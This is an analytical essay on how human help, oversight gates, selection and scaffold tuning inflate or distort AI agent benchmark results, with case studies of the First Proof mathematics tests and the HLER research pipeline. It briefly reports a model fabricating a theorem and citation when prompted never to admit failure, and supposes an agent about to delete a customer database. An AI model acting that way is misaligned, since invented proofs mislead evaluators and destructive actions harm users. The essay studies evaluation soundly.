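Researchers often describe all of this as having a "human in the loop". In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define the phrase as an approach in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. They trace it to several traditions that have since merged: aviation, where the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where human responses become training data. Under their definition, validating output could be oversight or selection, and feedback could be a safety warning or a hint. A reader who learns only that an agent had a human in the loop therefore can't tell whether the human helped it with the task.

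Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the "in the loop" metaphor itself is at fault. In early robotics, sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back to the machine, and a person could be part of that loop. But a person "kept in the loop" by a colleague only receives information and usually isn't expected to act on it. A writer can therefore use the phrase to suggest that someone has control when they may only be receiving information. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, and advise readers to find out whether the human took part in training or in decisions, what effect the human is supposed to have had, and whether there is evidence of that effect.

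They focus mainly on vendors and public bodies, who gain by making human involvement sound greater than it is. A researcher reporting what an agent can do is tempted to make it sound smaller, and can use the same vague phrase to do so.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer more exact terms, based on cause and effect. They call a person a gate if the process can't produce an output without her contribution, and a switch if the process would run by default but she can stop or change it. They define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared and well placed to monitor a process and intervene to substantially reduce the risks from AI. A person who must click "approve" on every output and always does so is a gate but provides no oversight.

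This distinguishes real oversight from empty approval, but not from tuning. Baum and Laux also count someone as a switch if they read a system's logs once a day or week and adjust its settings for future decisions. That is ordinary supervision in a hospital or a bank, but it is manual tuning in a benchmark test where the future decisions concern the same tasks. LangChain's developers did more or less the latter. One procedure can also include both oversight and tuning. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025), in *Depth and Autonomy*, recommend that social scientists keep models under close human control, with narrow subtasks and mandatory human checks, and add that researchers can repeat any step until they have a satisfactory prompt.

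### Five questions about an intervention

Where a person stands in the process matters less for a test result than what she knew, what she passed on and how long the effect lasted. Five questions bring this out:

1. Had the person seen results or answers?
2. Did the intervention carry information about the task?
3. Did a rule fixed beforehand call for it?
4. Does its effect persist into later runs?
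5. Will the same person, or someone like her, be present in real use?

Someone who has seen which attempts are failing can direct her help to those attempts. If she hasn't seen this, she will intervene in good and bad attempts alike, so the help and harm she does tend to cancel out. Knowing the correct answers is worse than knowing the scores, because she can steer the agent towards those answers without meaning to.

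A small amount of information from a person can decide the outcome. Suppose an agent can think of eight strategies for a problem, only one of which works, and it picks among them at random. It succeeds one time in eight. A person who names the right strategy supplies three bits of information (2³ = 8) and may raise the success rate to nearly 100%. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) gives a real example involving agents that build benchmarks for testing other models. The benchmark became substantially harder when a person curated the agent's source material, even though the agent and its working procedure stayed the same. Human direction also helped when the agent's own revisions had stopped working.

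Fixing a rule for when and how to intervene before the runs begin lets others repeat the intervention and stops the experimenter from saving it for the runs she wants to succeed. The intervention can still inflate the results, as it would if the rule were to give the agent the answer after three failures.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes intervening in a system from reconfiguring it by whether the change persists. A driver who pauses automatic parking while children walk past has intervened, and the car will park the same way next time. An engineer who permanently changes the distance at which the car turns has reconfigured it. In a test, a hint given for a single attempt affects the score on one task, while a line added to the system prompt affects every later task. Strictly speaking, adding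 that line creates a new pipeline, which needs its own score.

The last question is how the result will be used. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the person operating an AI system may not be the person overseeing it. In a laboratory, one developer often does both jobs and also wrote the prompts. A customer who buys the system gets only the knowledge the developer has written into it.

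### Hard cases

Whether it is fair to restart an agent after a crash depends on what caused the crash, even though the person restarting it has usually seen only an error message, not an answer, and tells the agent nothing new. Suppose an agent solves 45% of tasks, fails 45% and crashes on the remaining 10%. If crashes fall evenly across tasks and someone restarts each one until it finishes, the score becomes 50%. That is the fairer figure if the testing company's server was at fault. If the agent's own code filled the memory, the crash was one of its failures and the score should be 45%. Testers should decide before the run which errors allow a restart and how many restarts to allow, because afterwards it is easy to find an outside cause for a crash that lowered the score.

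Repairing a broken tool is harder to classify. Suppose the agent's search tool returned nothing for half the run because an account had expired. The researcher found the problem by reading failures, and the repair will persist, so on two of the five questions it resembles tuning. But restoring a tool to its documented behaviour adds no information about any task. Rewriting the tool to return results in a form this agent handles better is closer to tuning. Even a plain repair can inflate the score if the researcher then reruns only the failed tasks, because this gives them a second chance; rerunning every task avoids the problem.

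A veto on a dangerous action is the standard example of oversight. For example, an agent repairing a website is about to delete the customer database, and a person blocks the command. The person has told the agent only that this action is unacceptable. But if the agent then finds a safer route and completes the task, the veto has both prevented harm and turned a failure into a success, which raises the agent's score. A researcher who wants to know what the agent does unaided can block the action and still record the attempt as a failure.

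When a mathematician asks a model for a clearer proof, the wording of the request can help the model find an error. "Write out every step", sent automatically after every answer, gives no information about whether the answer is right. But if the mathematician writes "I don't follow the fourth step" and that step contains an error, the mathematician has located it for the model, even if the confusion was honest. Disputes about such requests arose over First Proof, a mathematics test for AI systems.

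Suggesting that the model retry a promising strategy is more clearly manual tuning. The person has read the failed attempt, judged one idea in it more promising than the rest, and told the model so, though no rule required it. The model came up with the idea, but that doesn't settle who deserves the credit, because recognising a good idea among several bad ones is a large part of solving a hard problem.

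Correcting a faulty grader differs from all of these because it changes only the measurement, not the agent's work. The correction may well be right, but people look for grading errors among the failures, which can inflate the score. Suppose an agent truly solves 250 of 500 tasks, and the grader misjudges 4% of correct solutions and 4% of incorrect ones. It wrongly fails ten solutions and wrongly passes ten, so the score is 50%, which happens to be right. A researcher who checks only the failures will restore the ten lost solutions and report 52%, which is too high even though each correction was accurate. Applying the corrected grader to every output from every system under comparison removes the bias, provided that somebody has also looked for false passes.

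When someone picks the best of five outputs, the effect on the reported score depends on what that person knows. If they consult the official grader, the score is pass@5, an optimistic measure. If they rely on their own judgement, the score will normally be lower, because they will sometimes choose wrongly. If software picks the output using tests that any user could run, no person has intervened and the selection is part of the pipeline.

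### The verdict depends on the claim

Each of these interventions is legitimate in itself, but it contaminates a test when it supplies something that the published claim omits or credits to someone else.

The strictest claim is "The model did this alone." It means that the model and its scaffold, which agents need, produced the result with no human contribution after the run started. The claim is compatible with operation under fixed rules, but not with a person giving hints, rescuing the run, or choosing among outputs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that evaluators begin with a round in which the agent gets no help, which is the direct way to support this claim.

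If the claim is "the model and an expert did this together", the expert's hints, corrections and choices are part of the system under test. The claim still excludes some help, such as an answer key given to the expert or a second, undisclosed expert. It also raises the question of what the expert could have done without the model. In *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), which tested 45 experienced participants and five models on programming tasks, models alone passed 0.67% of the tasks, people alone 18.89%, and people working with AI 31.11%.

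The comparison between people with and without AI is informative, but models alone score close to zero by design. Luo and colleagues accepted a type of task only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of its instances and each of several leading models solved at most 10%. They also built in tedious work to slow down people working by hand. The result shows that a person and a model together do better than either alone on some tasks, but it doesn't show how common such tasks are.

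Buyers care about how a product performs with its usual supervisor, and medical regulators already treat this as a separate question from how it performs alone. IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), a set of principles from an international forum of device regulators, recommends assessing the human-AI team in the intended setting "rather than just the device in isolation". For software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans, the US FDA's guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) distinguishes a standalone test of the software from a clinical test, in which the intended users work with it according to its instructions.

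A test with one kind of supervisor may not predict results with another. A developer who reads every step of a test run is a far better supervisor than most customers will have. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face a stream of permission requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Supervisors also change with practice. New users of the coding agent Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to figures reproduced by CFA UK, a professional body for investors. Experienced users do so in over 40% of sessions, but they also interrupt the agent more often.

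| Intervention | "The model did this alone" | "The model and an expert did this together" | "This product, with its usual supervisor, does this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart after a crash | Belongs if the fault was external and a prior rule allowed it | Belongs | Belongs if customers would restart it too |
| Repair of a broken tool | Belongs if it only restores the tool and all tasks rerun | Belongs on the same terms | Belongs if customers get the repaired tool |
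| Veto of a dangerous action | Contaminates, unless the attempt counts as failed | Belongs | Belongs if the usual supervisor would notice the danger |
| Request for a clearer proof | Contaminates if it points to a weak step | Belongs | Belongs if ordinary users could make the same request |
| Advice to retry a strategy | Contaminates | Belongs, as the expert's contribution | Contaminates if ordinary users lack the expertise |
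| Correction of the grader | Contaminates if applied only to failures | The same | The same |
| Choice of the best of five | Contaminates if a person chooses | Belongs if the expert has no answer key | Belongs if customers see five outputs and choose |

The table omits manual tuning on the test tasks because it distorts all three claims whenever they are about a success rate. A prompt tuned on those tasks inflates the agent's success rate on them, whether or not an expert works alongside it. Tuning to the task doesn't undermine a claim about a single achievement, such as the proof of a particular theorem, because the theorem was the goal and a correct proof is correct however many attempts came before it. But such a claim can still give the system too much credit if a person supplied the decisive step, and readers may misjudge how often the system could do the same again.

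### The case for measuring people and AI together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that testing a system with nobody present is not always best. Most AI systems work with or around people, so few users need to know how a system performs alone. Benchmarks also influence what developers build, and tests of solo performance reward systems that replace people over systems that ask good questions, admit uncertainty or adapt to a partner. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues showing that maximising a system's own accuracy can make the human-AI team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the system will err. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, already measure what a person can do with the model, since testing the model alone would greatly underestimate the risk.

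The best evidence for their position comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. They randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever it liked, typically a search engine. Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of doing so.

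The transcripts show where things went wrong between the models and their users. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, and even then people often left it out of their final answers. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. These models are now old, and the exact figures would probably differ with current ones. But the experiment refutes the general assumption that a system that scores well alone will do well when people use it. It also shows that human involvement can lower a score as well as raise it. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which similarly found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones.

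An obvious objection to testing with real participants is that recruiting them is slow and every change to the system requires new ones. Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of testing: cheap standalone benchmarks for screening, simulated users for developing a design, and real participants for systems close to release. The middle tier calls for caution, because when Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the scores were higher and only weakly related to those of real people. Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulated users probably understate human bias and fatigue, and they would not let them replace real participants in the final tier.

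Joint scores also have an attribution problem that adding participants can't solve. A strong expert can compensate for a weak model, so the score doesn't show how much each contributed. Kulveit and colleagues don't want to abolish standalone tests, and their argument is best read as a case for publishing both standalone and joint scores, clearly labelled. It doesn't support presenting a score as the model's own when it includes unrecorded human help.

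### When a safety gate improves the figures

Oversight that gives an agent no information can still bias a result if the overseer decides which outputs count. Suppose an agent writes 100 research papers, half of them sound. A reviewer withholds 40 of the 50 flawed papers and, by mistake, 5 of the sound ones. Of the 55 papers she releases, 45 are sound, or 82%. The agent has not improved, and readers get 45 sound papers instead of 50. It is accurate to report either that 82% of released papers are sound or that 45% of attempts led to a sound released paper, but the first figure makes the agent look more reliable.

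*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a large experiment on HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), a pipeline in which LLM agents propose a question about a dataset, analyse the data and draft a paper. A person controls three gates: choosing the research question, reviewing the method for establishing cause and effect, and deciding whether to publish. According to the original description of the system, *HLER* (2026), the person at the first gate selects among questions the agents have generated, before any results exist. The person at the publication gate has seen the results and can refuse to publish them.

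The main experiment compared HLER with an ungated version that advanced automatically from stage to stage. Each version ran 25 times on each of four datasets, including the much-studied UK Biobank and population registers from Qing-dynasty China, for a total of 200 runs. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with identical prompts for the reasoning agents they shared. Three experts, who were not told which version had produced a run, judged whether the question was feasible, whether the method could support a causal conclusion, and whether the text matched the results.

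| Share of 100 runs | HLER | Ungated version |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible question | 83% | 37% |
| Credible causal method | 65% | 31% |
| Text consistent with results | 78% | 29% |
| Counted as a failure | 16% | 72% |

The study's headline result is the fall from 72% to 16%, which was steepest for the Qing registers, from 88% to 16%. The result depends on a counting rule, which Zhu and colleagues state openly, that a run fails if the output the pipeline finally approves or advances has a critical defect. If the person at the gate refuses to approve a flawed study, the run counts as a successful "containment". In one such run, the agents tried to estimate the effect of a rural health insurance scheme on inflammation by comparing rural with urban residents. This comparison requires the two groups to have followed parallel trends before the scheme began, and a standard check showed clearly that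 they had not. Early drafts played this down, and the person at the gate finally declined to publish. The ungated version had nobody to refuse approval, so all its defective runs counted as failures.

The paper doesn't give the number of refusals, but its other figures set a minimum. Thirty-five HLER runs lacked a credible causal method, yet only 16 runs were counted as failures, so at least 19 defective runs were not. In the ungated version, 71 runs had inconsistent text and 72 were counted as failures, as one would expect if any defect made a run fail. By that standard, HLER's failure rate would be at least 35%, and HLER would have cut failures by about half at best, whereas the headline figures imply a cut of more than three-quarters. If at least 19 runs ended in refusal, HLER approved at most 81 papers, and the 16 counted as failures make up about a fifth or more of those approved.

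Zhu and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that HLER exists to stop unreliable claims from going forward and doesn't have to turn every run into a publishable paper. This is reasonable for a claim about the whole workflow, including its gatekeepers. A journal editor wants to receive few bad papers, regardless of what happened to the runs that were stopped. But the rule can't measure how well a pipeline does research, because a gatekeeper who refused everything would reduce the failure rate to zero.

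The headline comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the gates, because HLER prepared and analysed its data with fixed, tested code, whereas the ungated version let the model write its own. Zhu and colleagues ran a further 80 runs on two of the datasets, switching the gates and the fixed code on and off separately, with 20 runs for each combination. The gates reduced failures from seven runs to four with the fixed code, and from fourteen to nine without it. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ .48 and .20). Refusals also count as successes here, so some or all of the gates' apparent benefit could come from flawed papers that the agents still wrote and a person then withheld.

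## First Proof: a mathematics test before and after control of human help

First Proof is a series of tests in which AI systems try to prove research-level mathematical statements. A group of mathematicians ran it three times in 2026. In February they published ten problems and let entrants use their systems however they liked. For the second and third batches they ran the systems themselves and allowed no human input.

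### Ten problems and a definition of autonomy

Eleven mathematicians prepared the first batch of problems. Each problem had come up in the research of one of them, who had an unpublished proof of about five pages or less. Most were lemmas, smaller results proved on the way to a larger one. The organisers posted the encrypted answers, released the problems on 5 February and revealed the answers late on 13 February. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that they wanted to know how well AI systems solve such problems "on their own, without an expert in the loop".

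*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) quotes a passage from the First Proof website that defines a solution. The system had to autonomously produce a proof that met the standards of the mathematical literature. It "should not rely on human input for any mathematical idea or content", or for help in isolating the core of the problem. The passage doesn't mention people choosing among a system's answers.

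Nobody enforced this definition. The organisers said entrants should "ideally" share a complete transcript, but didn't require one or check whether any system had worked alone. They left grading to informal discussion on an online forum. They had warned from the start that ten questions without a grading scheme were not a benchmark, and hoped the exercise would help them design one.

The organisers also tried the problems on two public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, with two prompts, one of which discouraged web searches. They didn't discuss the answers with the models, although they expected that discussion would improve them. The best answer to problem 9 was essentially correct. The best answer to problem 10 was correct and more efficient than the problem author's solution, though its main idea had already appeared in an existing paper. This baseline of two problems still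 involves some selection, because the organisers reported the best answers they got, and other answers to problem 9 reached the opposite conclusion.

### What OpenAI's staff did

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and published its attempts at midnight, just after the answers came out. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February, describes "limited human supervision" that took four forms:

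- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.
- After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs.
- They arranged exchanges between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style.
- For some problems, they used their own judgement to pick the best of a few attempts.

The model was also changing, because OpenAI was still training it. James Lee, a researcher at the company, first tried it over a weekend, when it solved problems 9 and 10, the two that public models had also solved. By his estimate, later versions solved at least three more, including problem 6 and, two days after that, problem 4. OpenAI's statement gives no breakdown by problem, so a reader can't tell whether those later successes came from the extra training, a retried strategy or simply another attempt.

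The retry suggestions were manual tuning and are hard to reconcile with the website's definition, which excludes help in isolating the core of the problem. The requests for clarification are harder to classify. OpenAI says they were meant to make the reasoning easier to verify. Feng and colleagues, who work on a competing system at Google DeepMind, thought a proof involving such requests might still count as autonomous if the full transcript were public and observers agreed that the human had contributed no mathematics. But they added that only an expert would know which weak points to ask about in problems this hard.

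The blog post *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, by Silicon Reckoner, calls OpenAI's human input "strictly against the rules". It also quotes a journalist's report that several other submissions seemed to come from weeklong dialogues checked by mathematicians. The charge against OpenAI is fair for any advice that supplied mathematical content, but "rules" is a strong word for a definition that the organisers did not enforce. OpenAI conceded that its process was a "fast sprint" and not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

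OpenAI estimated that at least five of its ten attempts, on problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had a high chance of being correct. It had at first also believed its proof of problem 2, but withdrew that claim after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Problem 2 asks for a single function that works for every member of a large family of cases. According to the commentary, the public models in the organisers' trials sometimes chose a different function for each case, which is a much easier problem with a known solution. In the best trial, ChatGPT found a suitable function and correctly reduced the problem to one key point, but then relied on a condition that can never hold. OpenAI's attempt may not have failed in the same way, but a proof of this kind can have a correct outline and still fail at a crucial step. The people who picked the best attempts also had to spot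 such errors, and presumably could have missed some.

OpenAI later added an appendix to its proofs with prompt patterns and examples that "aim to simulate" the manual interactions. These give readers an idea of the kind of help the model received, but outsiders need the actual messages in their original order to judge whether a particular request pointed to an error.

### Aletheia and the choice between two agents

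Google DeepMind's entry, Aletheia, is a mathematics agent built on the company's Gemini models. Feng and colleagues pasted in each problem verbatim. They then used a fixed prompt to have Gemini 3 Deep Think check each of Aletheia's proofs line by line and label it correct, fixable or wrong. The model rewrote the fixable proofs itself, and the process discarded the wrong ones. Nobody intervened while the system generated its solutions, and the team did not ask it to clarify anything, even steps they didn't understand. They documented this in a human-AI interaction card, a short chart of who supplied what, and published the raw prompts and outputs. They emailed their solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline.

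The team ran two versions of the agent on different base models and named one preferred solution for each problem. Both agents offered solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four. Experts, some of them affiliated with Google, eventually reached these verdicts:

| Problem | Agent A | Agent B | Credited to the best of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct | Yes |
| 5 | Correct | Misinterpreted the question | Yes |
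| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct | Yes |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, by five votes to two | Yes |
| 9 | Correct | Correct | Yes |
| 10 | Correct | Correct | Yes |
| Total correct | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Agent A solved four problems and agent B solved five, an average of 4.5. Taking the better of the two answers to each problem raises the score to six, a third above that average. Problems 2, 9 and 10 were the only ones both agents solved. If problem 8 doesn't count, each agent solved four and the combined score is five.

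These totals slightly overstate how much the team's choices helped, because they include solutions that nobody had read when the team submitted. The researchers had begun with a third agent, which used more computation on each problem, and stopped it after it had solved problems 2 and 9. To keep to two attempts per problem, they waited until the last evening to run agent B on problems 2, 5 and 9, and left its answers unread. Among the solutions they had read by the deadline, only problems 7 and 8 had both a correct proof and an incorrect one. Picking at random would have given five correct solutions on average, and the team's choices gave six.

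Feng and colleagues concluded that the rules didn't forbid experts from selecting the best of several attempts, but wrote that doing so offers a "potentially huge performance advantage" that has little to do with what the AI can do. They also acknowledge that they used their own expertise to name the preferred solutions. Humans therefore made a small contribution, after the agents had finished.

Software would have struggled to make the same choices. The fixed checking prompt rejected one attempt at problem 3 but passed all twelve solutions in the table, nine of which were correct. It labelled agent A's proof of problem 7 fixable, but the rewritten version was still wrong. The proof relied on the claim that if a symmetry of order two moves every point of a space, the space's Euler characteristic (a number describing its overall shape) must be even. This holds for suitably finite spaces but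 not in general, and the organisers' commentary mentions the same fallacy. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a later test in which an agent based on GPT-5.4 tried to find the flaw. The researchers first helped the agent by removing the second of the proof's two arguments and adding an assumption that specialists take for granted, because the second argument or the missing assumption could have distracted it from the real error.

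The experts also found the proofs hard to judge. The team had assessed nine of the twelve solutions by the deadline, and it later reversed three of those verdicts. It had marked agent A's answer to problem 8 correct, and had marked agent A's answer to problem 10 incorrect because of a misunderstanding with one expert. It had guessed that agent B's proof of problem 7 was wrong, partly because the proof arrived late and few people at the company knew the field.

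On problem 8, which concerns smoothing a surface made of flat faces, three outside specialists had approved agent B's proof before the deadline. A mathematician at Google then expressed reservations, so the team sought more opinions. Of the seven experts eventually consulted, five called the proof correct and two called it incomplete. None found an error. They disagreed about whether a proof that should be "publishable after minor revisions" could include a sketchy passage where the smoothing near the corners has to extend along the edges, so one of Aletheia's six credits depends on how strictly the experts applied that standard. The author of the problem had found gaps at the same step in the public models' answers.

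Two of the team's colleagues also solved problem 10 with the publicly available Gemini 3 Deep Think, by sampling its outputs and combining the best ones. Their solution was as efficient as the one agent A had found alone, and it took much less computation. Feng and colleagues reported it separately and said it was not strictly autonomous.

### The second batch

After the first batch, it was sometimes hard to tell how much of a solution came from the AI and how much from mathematicians "guiding or coaxing it", according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. So the organisers took over the testing. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems, this time with human proofs of up to eight pages.

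Each system had to be a piece of code that called publicly available models, took in the ten problems and returned solutions within 24 hours, with no further interaction. Between 28 May and 1 June, the organisers ran each system on a fresh rented server. They later published the logs, the code, the solutions and the referees' reports. They describe the systems' autonomy in this batch as "near-guaranteed". The teams could put their own expertise into their scaffolds beforehand, but only as general advice, because they hadn't seen the problems.

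Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each solution to two or three referees. An editorial board then rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass. A proof with an error or gap could pass only if the referee was so confident that an expert could repair it that they saw no need to check the repair.

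| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

The four systems produced 39 solutions, and 17 of them passed. Seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system, but no single system passed on more than six.

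The missing fortieth solution was ProofCouncil's answer to problem 6. Errors on OpenAI's servers lasted longer than the scaffold allowed for, so the entry stayed blank. ChatGPT's answer to the same problem, which passed, came from what the organisers call a "separate retry". ProofCouncil got no second chance on that problem, which may have been justified, because coping with server errors is arguably part of a scaffold's job. The organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have earned the top rating on the problem without the errors, and Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave the best system's score as "six or seven".

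Forbidding all human intervention can also make a system look worse than it is. Princeton's team reported signs that an unforeseen timing fault had corrupted at least four calls to its model. A developer watching the run would probably have restarted it, and Momus might then have passed more problems. But several of its answers contained basic mathematical errors, so the fault may not explain much of the gap.

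OpenAI's prompt, the same for all ten problems, told the model to work very hard and "not return until a complete proof is achieved". On problem 4, where no system made substantial progress, the model cited a theorem essentially equivalent to the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author that contains no such theorem. The prompt may have encouraged this kind of fabrication, because it gave the model no option to report failure, and the scoring didn't penalise a wrong proof any more than a blank page.

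For an informal community experiment with separate problems in June and July, the organisers still let people use their systems as they wished, but asked them to submit a complete transcript specifying the human involvement and a record of the computing resources used.

### The third batch

In October, the organisers changed the scoring so that wrong answers could earn negative marks, to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they had no proof (First Proof, 2026). The human proofs were up to 12 pages long. Each system again had 24 hours and no human input. Referees scored each solution separately for correctness, exposition and attribution, without knowing which system had written it (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026).

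ProofCouncil, now built mainly on newer models including GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. A system based on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, cost about $2,000 to run and solved none. The other two entrants were MerLean, from an academic team, and Anthropic's Siege, which left some problems blank. Every problem was solved by at least one system. According to the press release, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than in the previous batch, which implies seven in June. The total in the editorial decisions is six, so the press release figure seems to include the problem lost to server errors.

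By October, publicly available AI could solve most problems of this kind without human help. The writing and citations were weaker than the mathematics, and the referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. The teams had months to study the logs and referees' reports from June. Any improvements they made from these were legitimate development, because the organisers tested them on new problems.

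### Why the batches don't measure the effect of human help

The difference between the February and June results does not measure the value of human help, because too much else changed. The best February entry claimed six problems, with experts choosing between two agents, and the best June entry passed six with no human input. These results don't establish that human help made no difference, or that it helped a lot in February and improved models made up for its absence in June.

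| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of human proofs | About 5 pages or less | Up to 8 pages | Up to 12 pages |
| Eligible systems | Any, including unreleased ones | Code calling public models | Code calling public models |
| Who ran them | Entrants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Human input during the run | Unverified | None | None |
| Grading | Informal discussion | Blinded referees | Blinded referees, negative marks possible |
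| Best single entry | 6, by its own team's count | 6 | 9 |

The organisers also chose the June problems differently. They had the problems' authors try each candidate on several models beforehand, including weaker versions of GPT-5.5 than the one they later tested, to weed out problems with a standard solution or a close match in the literature. None of those models solved any of the final ten. In February, the organisers had tried about 20 questions on public models, partly to find the limits of what the models could do, and had kept some that a model could answer. The June set may therefore have been harder for AI, even apart from its longer proofs.

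The entrants also differed, as neither OpenAI's February model nor Aletheia took part in June. Aletheia could not enter because models had to be public, according to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in Nature. The June referees also graded more strictly, and might have reached a different verdict on a proof like Aletheia's answer to problem 8, which some experts considered too sketchy.

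Comparing the two big February entries doesn't isolate the effect of help either. OpenAI counted problems 4 and 6 among its likely successes, while Aletheia returned no solution to them. OpenAI's hints might explain this difference, but so might a stronger model or Aletheia's tendency to return no answer when its confidence is low. Aletheia, in turn, got credit for problems 2, 7 and 8, which were not on OpenAI's list.

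UCLA's system passed five of the ten problems in June. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), an overlapping UCLA team, report that a newer system called Ansatz passed all ten. Nine of those passes are based on a model verifier accepting the proof, and the tenth is for a partial result. Some of the searches also continued beyond the initial run. Jiang and colleagues say that these outcomes differ from validation by experts. Because the scaffold, the search time and the grader all changed between the two results, it is impossible to tell how much the mathematics improved.

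Aletheia's table comes closest to a controlled comparison in this case, because it gives totals with and without selection for the same solutions and verdicts. Nothing comparable exists for OpenAI's hints. To measure their effect, researchers would have to give one fixed model the same problems many times, supply expert suggestions in a random half of the attempts, and have referees grade every proof without knowing which attempts had received suggestions.

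## Editing the scaffold between runs

First Proof barred human help during a run, but teams could put as much expertise as they liked into their scaffolds beforehand. This preparation can change a score a great deal. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds with the same model moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It concluded that the scaffold affects results on agent benchmarks more than any other part of the set-up, especially for weaker models.

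Differences of this size make the "harness drift" that Moghadasi and Ghaderi described so misleading. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, to compare models, and a leading product, such as Claude Code, to find out what the best systems can do. Even the software that connects the scaffold to the model can affect scores. On tau-bench, where the agent deals with a simulated user, the Chinese AI company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one.

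Epoch AI's comparison provides much less evidence about the effect of tuning. It compares finished scaffolds without measuring how much work people had put into each or whether they had studied the test tasks. The "up to 15 points" figure is also the gap between the best and worst results, so it includes some run-to-run noise. Measuring the effect of tuning requires testing the same scaffold before and after people edit it.

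Scaffolds can matter even more in a specialised field. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of how well agents analyse spatial biology data, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic scaffold, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in an agent called Latch. The paper reports no Latch results for other models, so the gain may depend on the model. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), where AI agents write scaffolds for other models, a scaffold written by Claude Opus 5.5 raised MiniMax M3's average score from 0.11 in Claude Code to 0.34, but GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 scored lower in it than in Claude Code. Each model attempted only five tasks, though, so one extra success on an all-or-nothing task adds 0.2 to the average, which is most of MiniMax's gain.

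### Engineers with ninety minutes

The most direct evidence on human tuning comes from a randomised experiment. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath et al., 2026) presents a system that reads the records of many agent runs and writes a report on why the agent fails. To test whether such reports help, the researchers asked professional software engineers to improve a scaffold within a fixed time. They randomly gave each engineer a report from either Insights Generator or a simpler system, a team of Claude Code agents, without saying which.

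The first experiment used SpreadsheetBench, in which an agent edits an Excel workbook, for example by filtering data or writing formulas. Software then checks the resulting cells. Each engineer had 90 minutes, a coding assistant, $50 of model use, records of 250 earlier attempts and 50 development tasks. They could rewrite the prompts and the agent's main loop, but could not change the model (Claude Opus 4.6) or the five-turn limit. Manglik and colleagues then ran each edited scaffold three times on 100 held-out tasks and averaged the scores.

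The second experiment used APEX-Agents, a set of long tasks in law, investment banking and consulting that take about 13 times as many tool calls. The engineers had 20 development tasks and two hours for editing, and each edited scaffold was run once on 144 held-out tasks.

| | SpreadsheetBench | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers per group | 6 | 8 |
| Unmodified scaffold | 27.0% | 19.4% |
| Edited with the simpler report | 43.2% (± 4.1) | 18.4% (± 0.8) |
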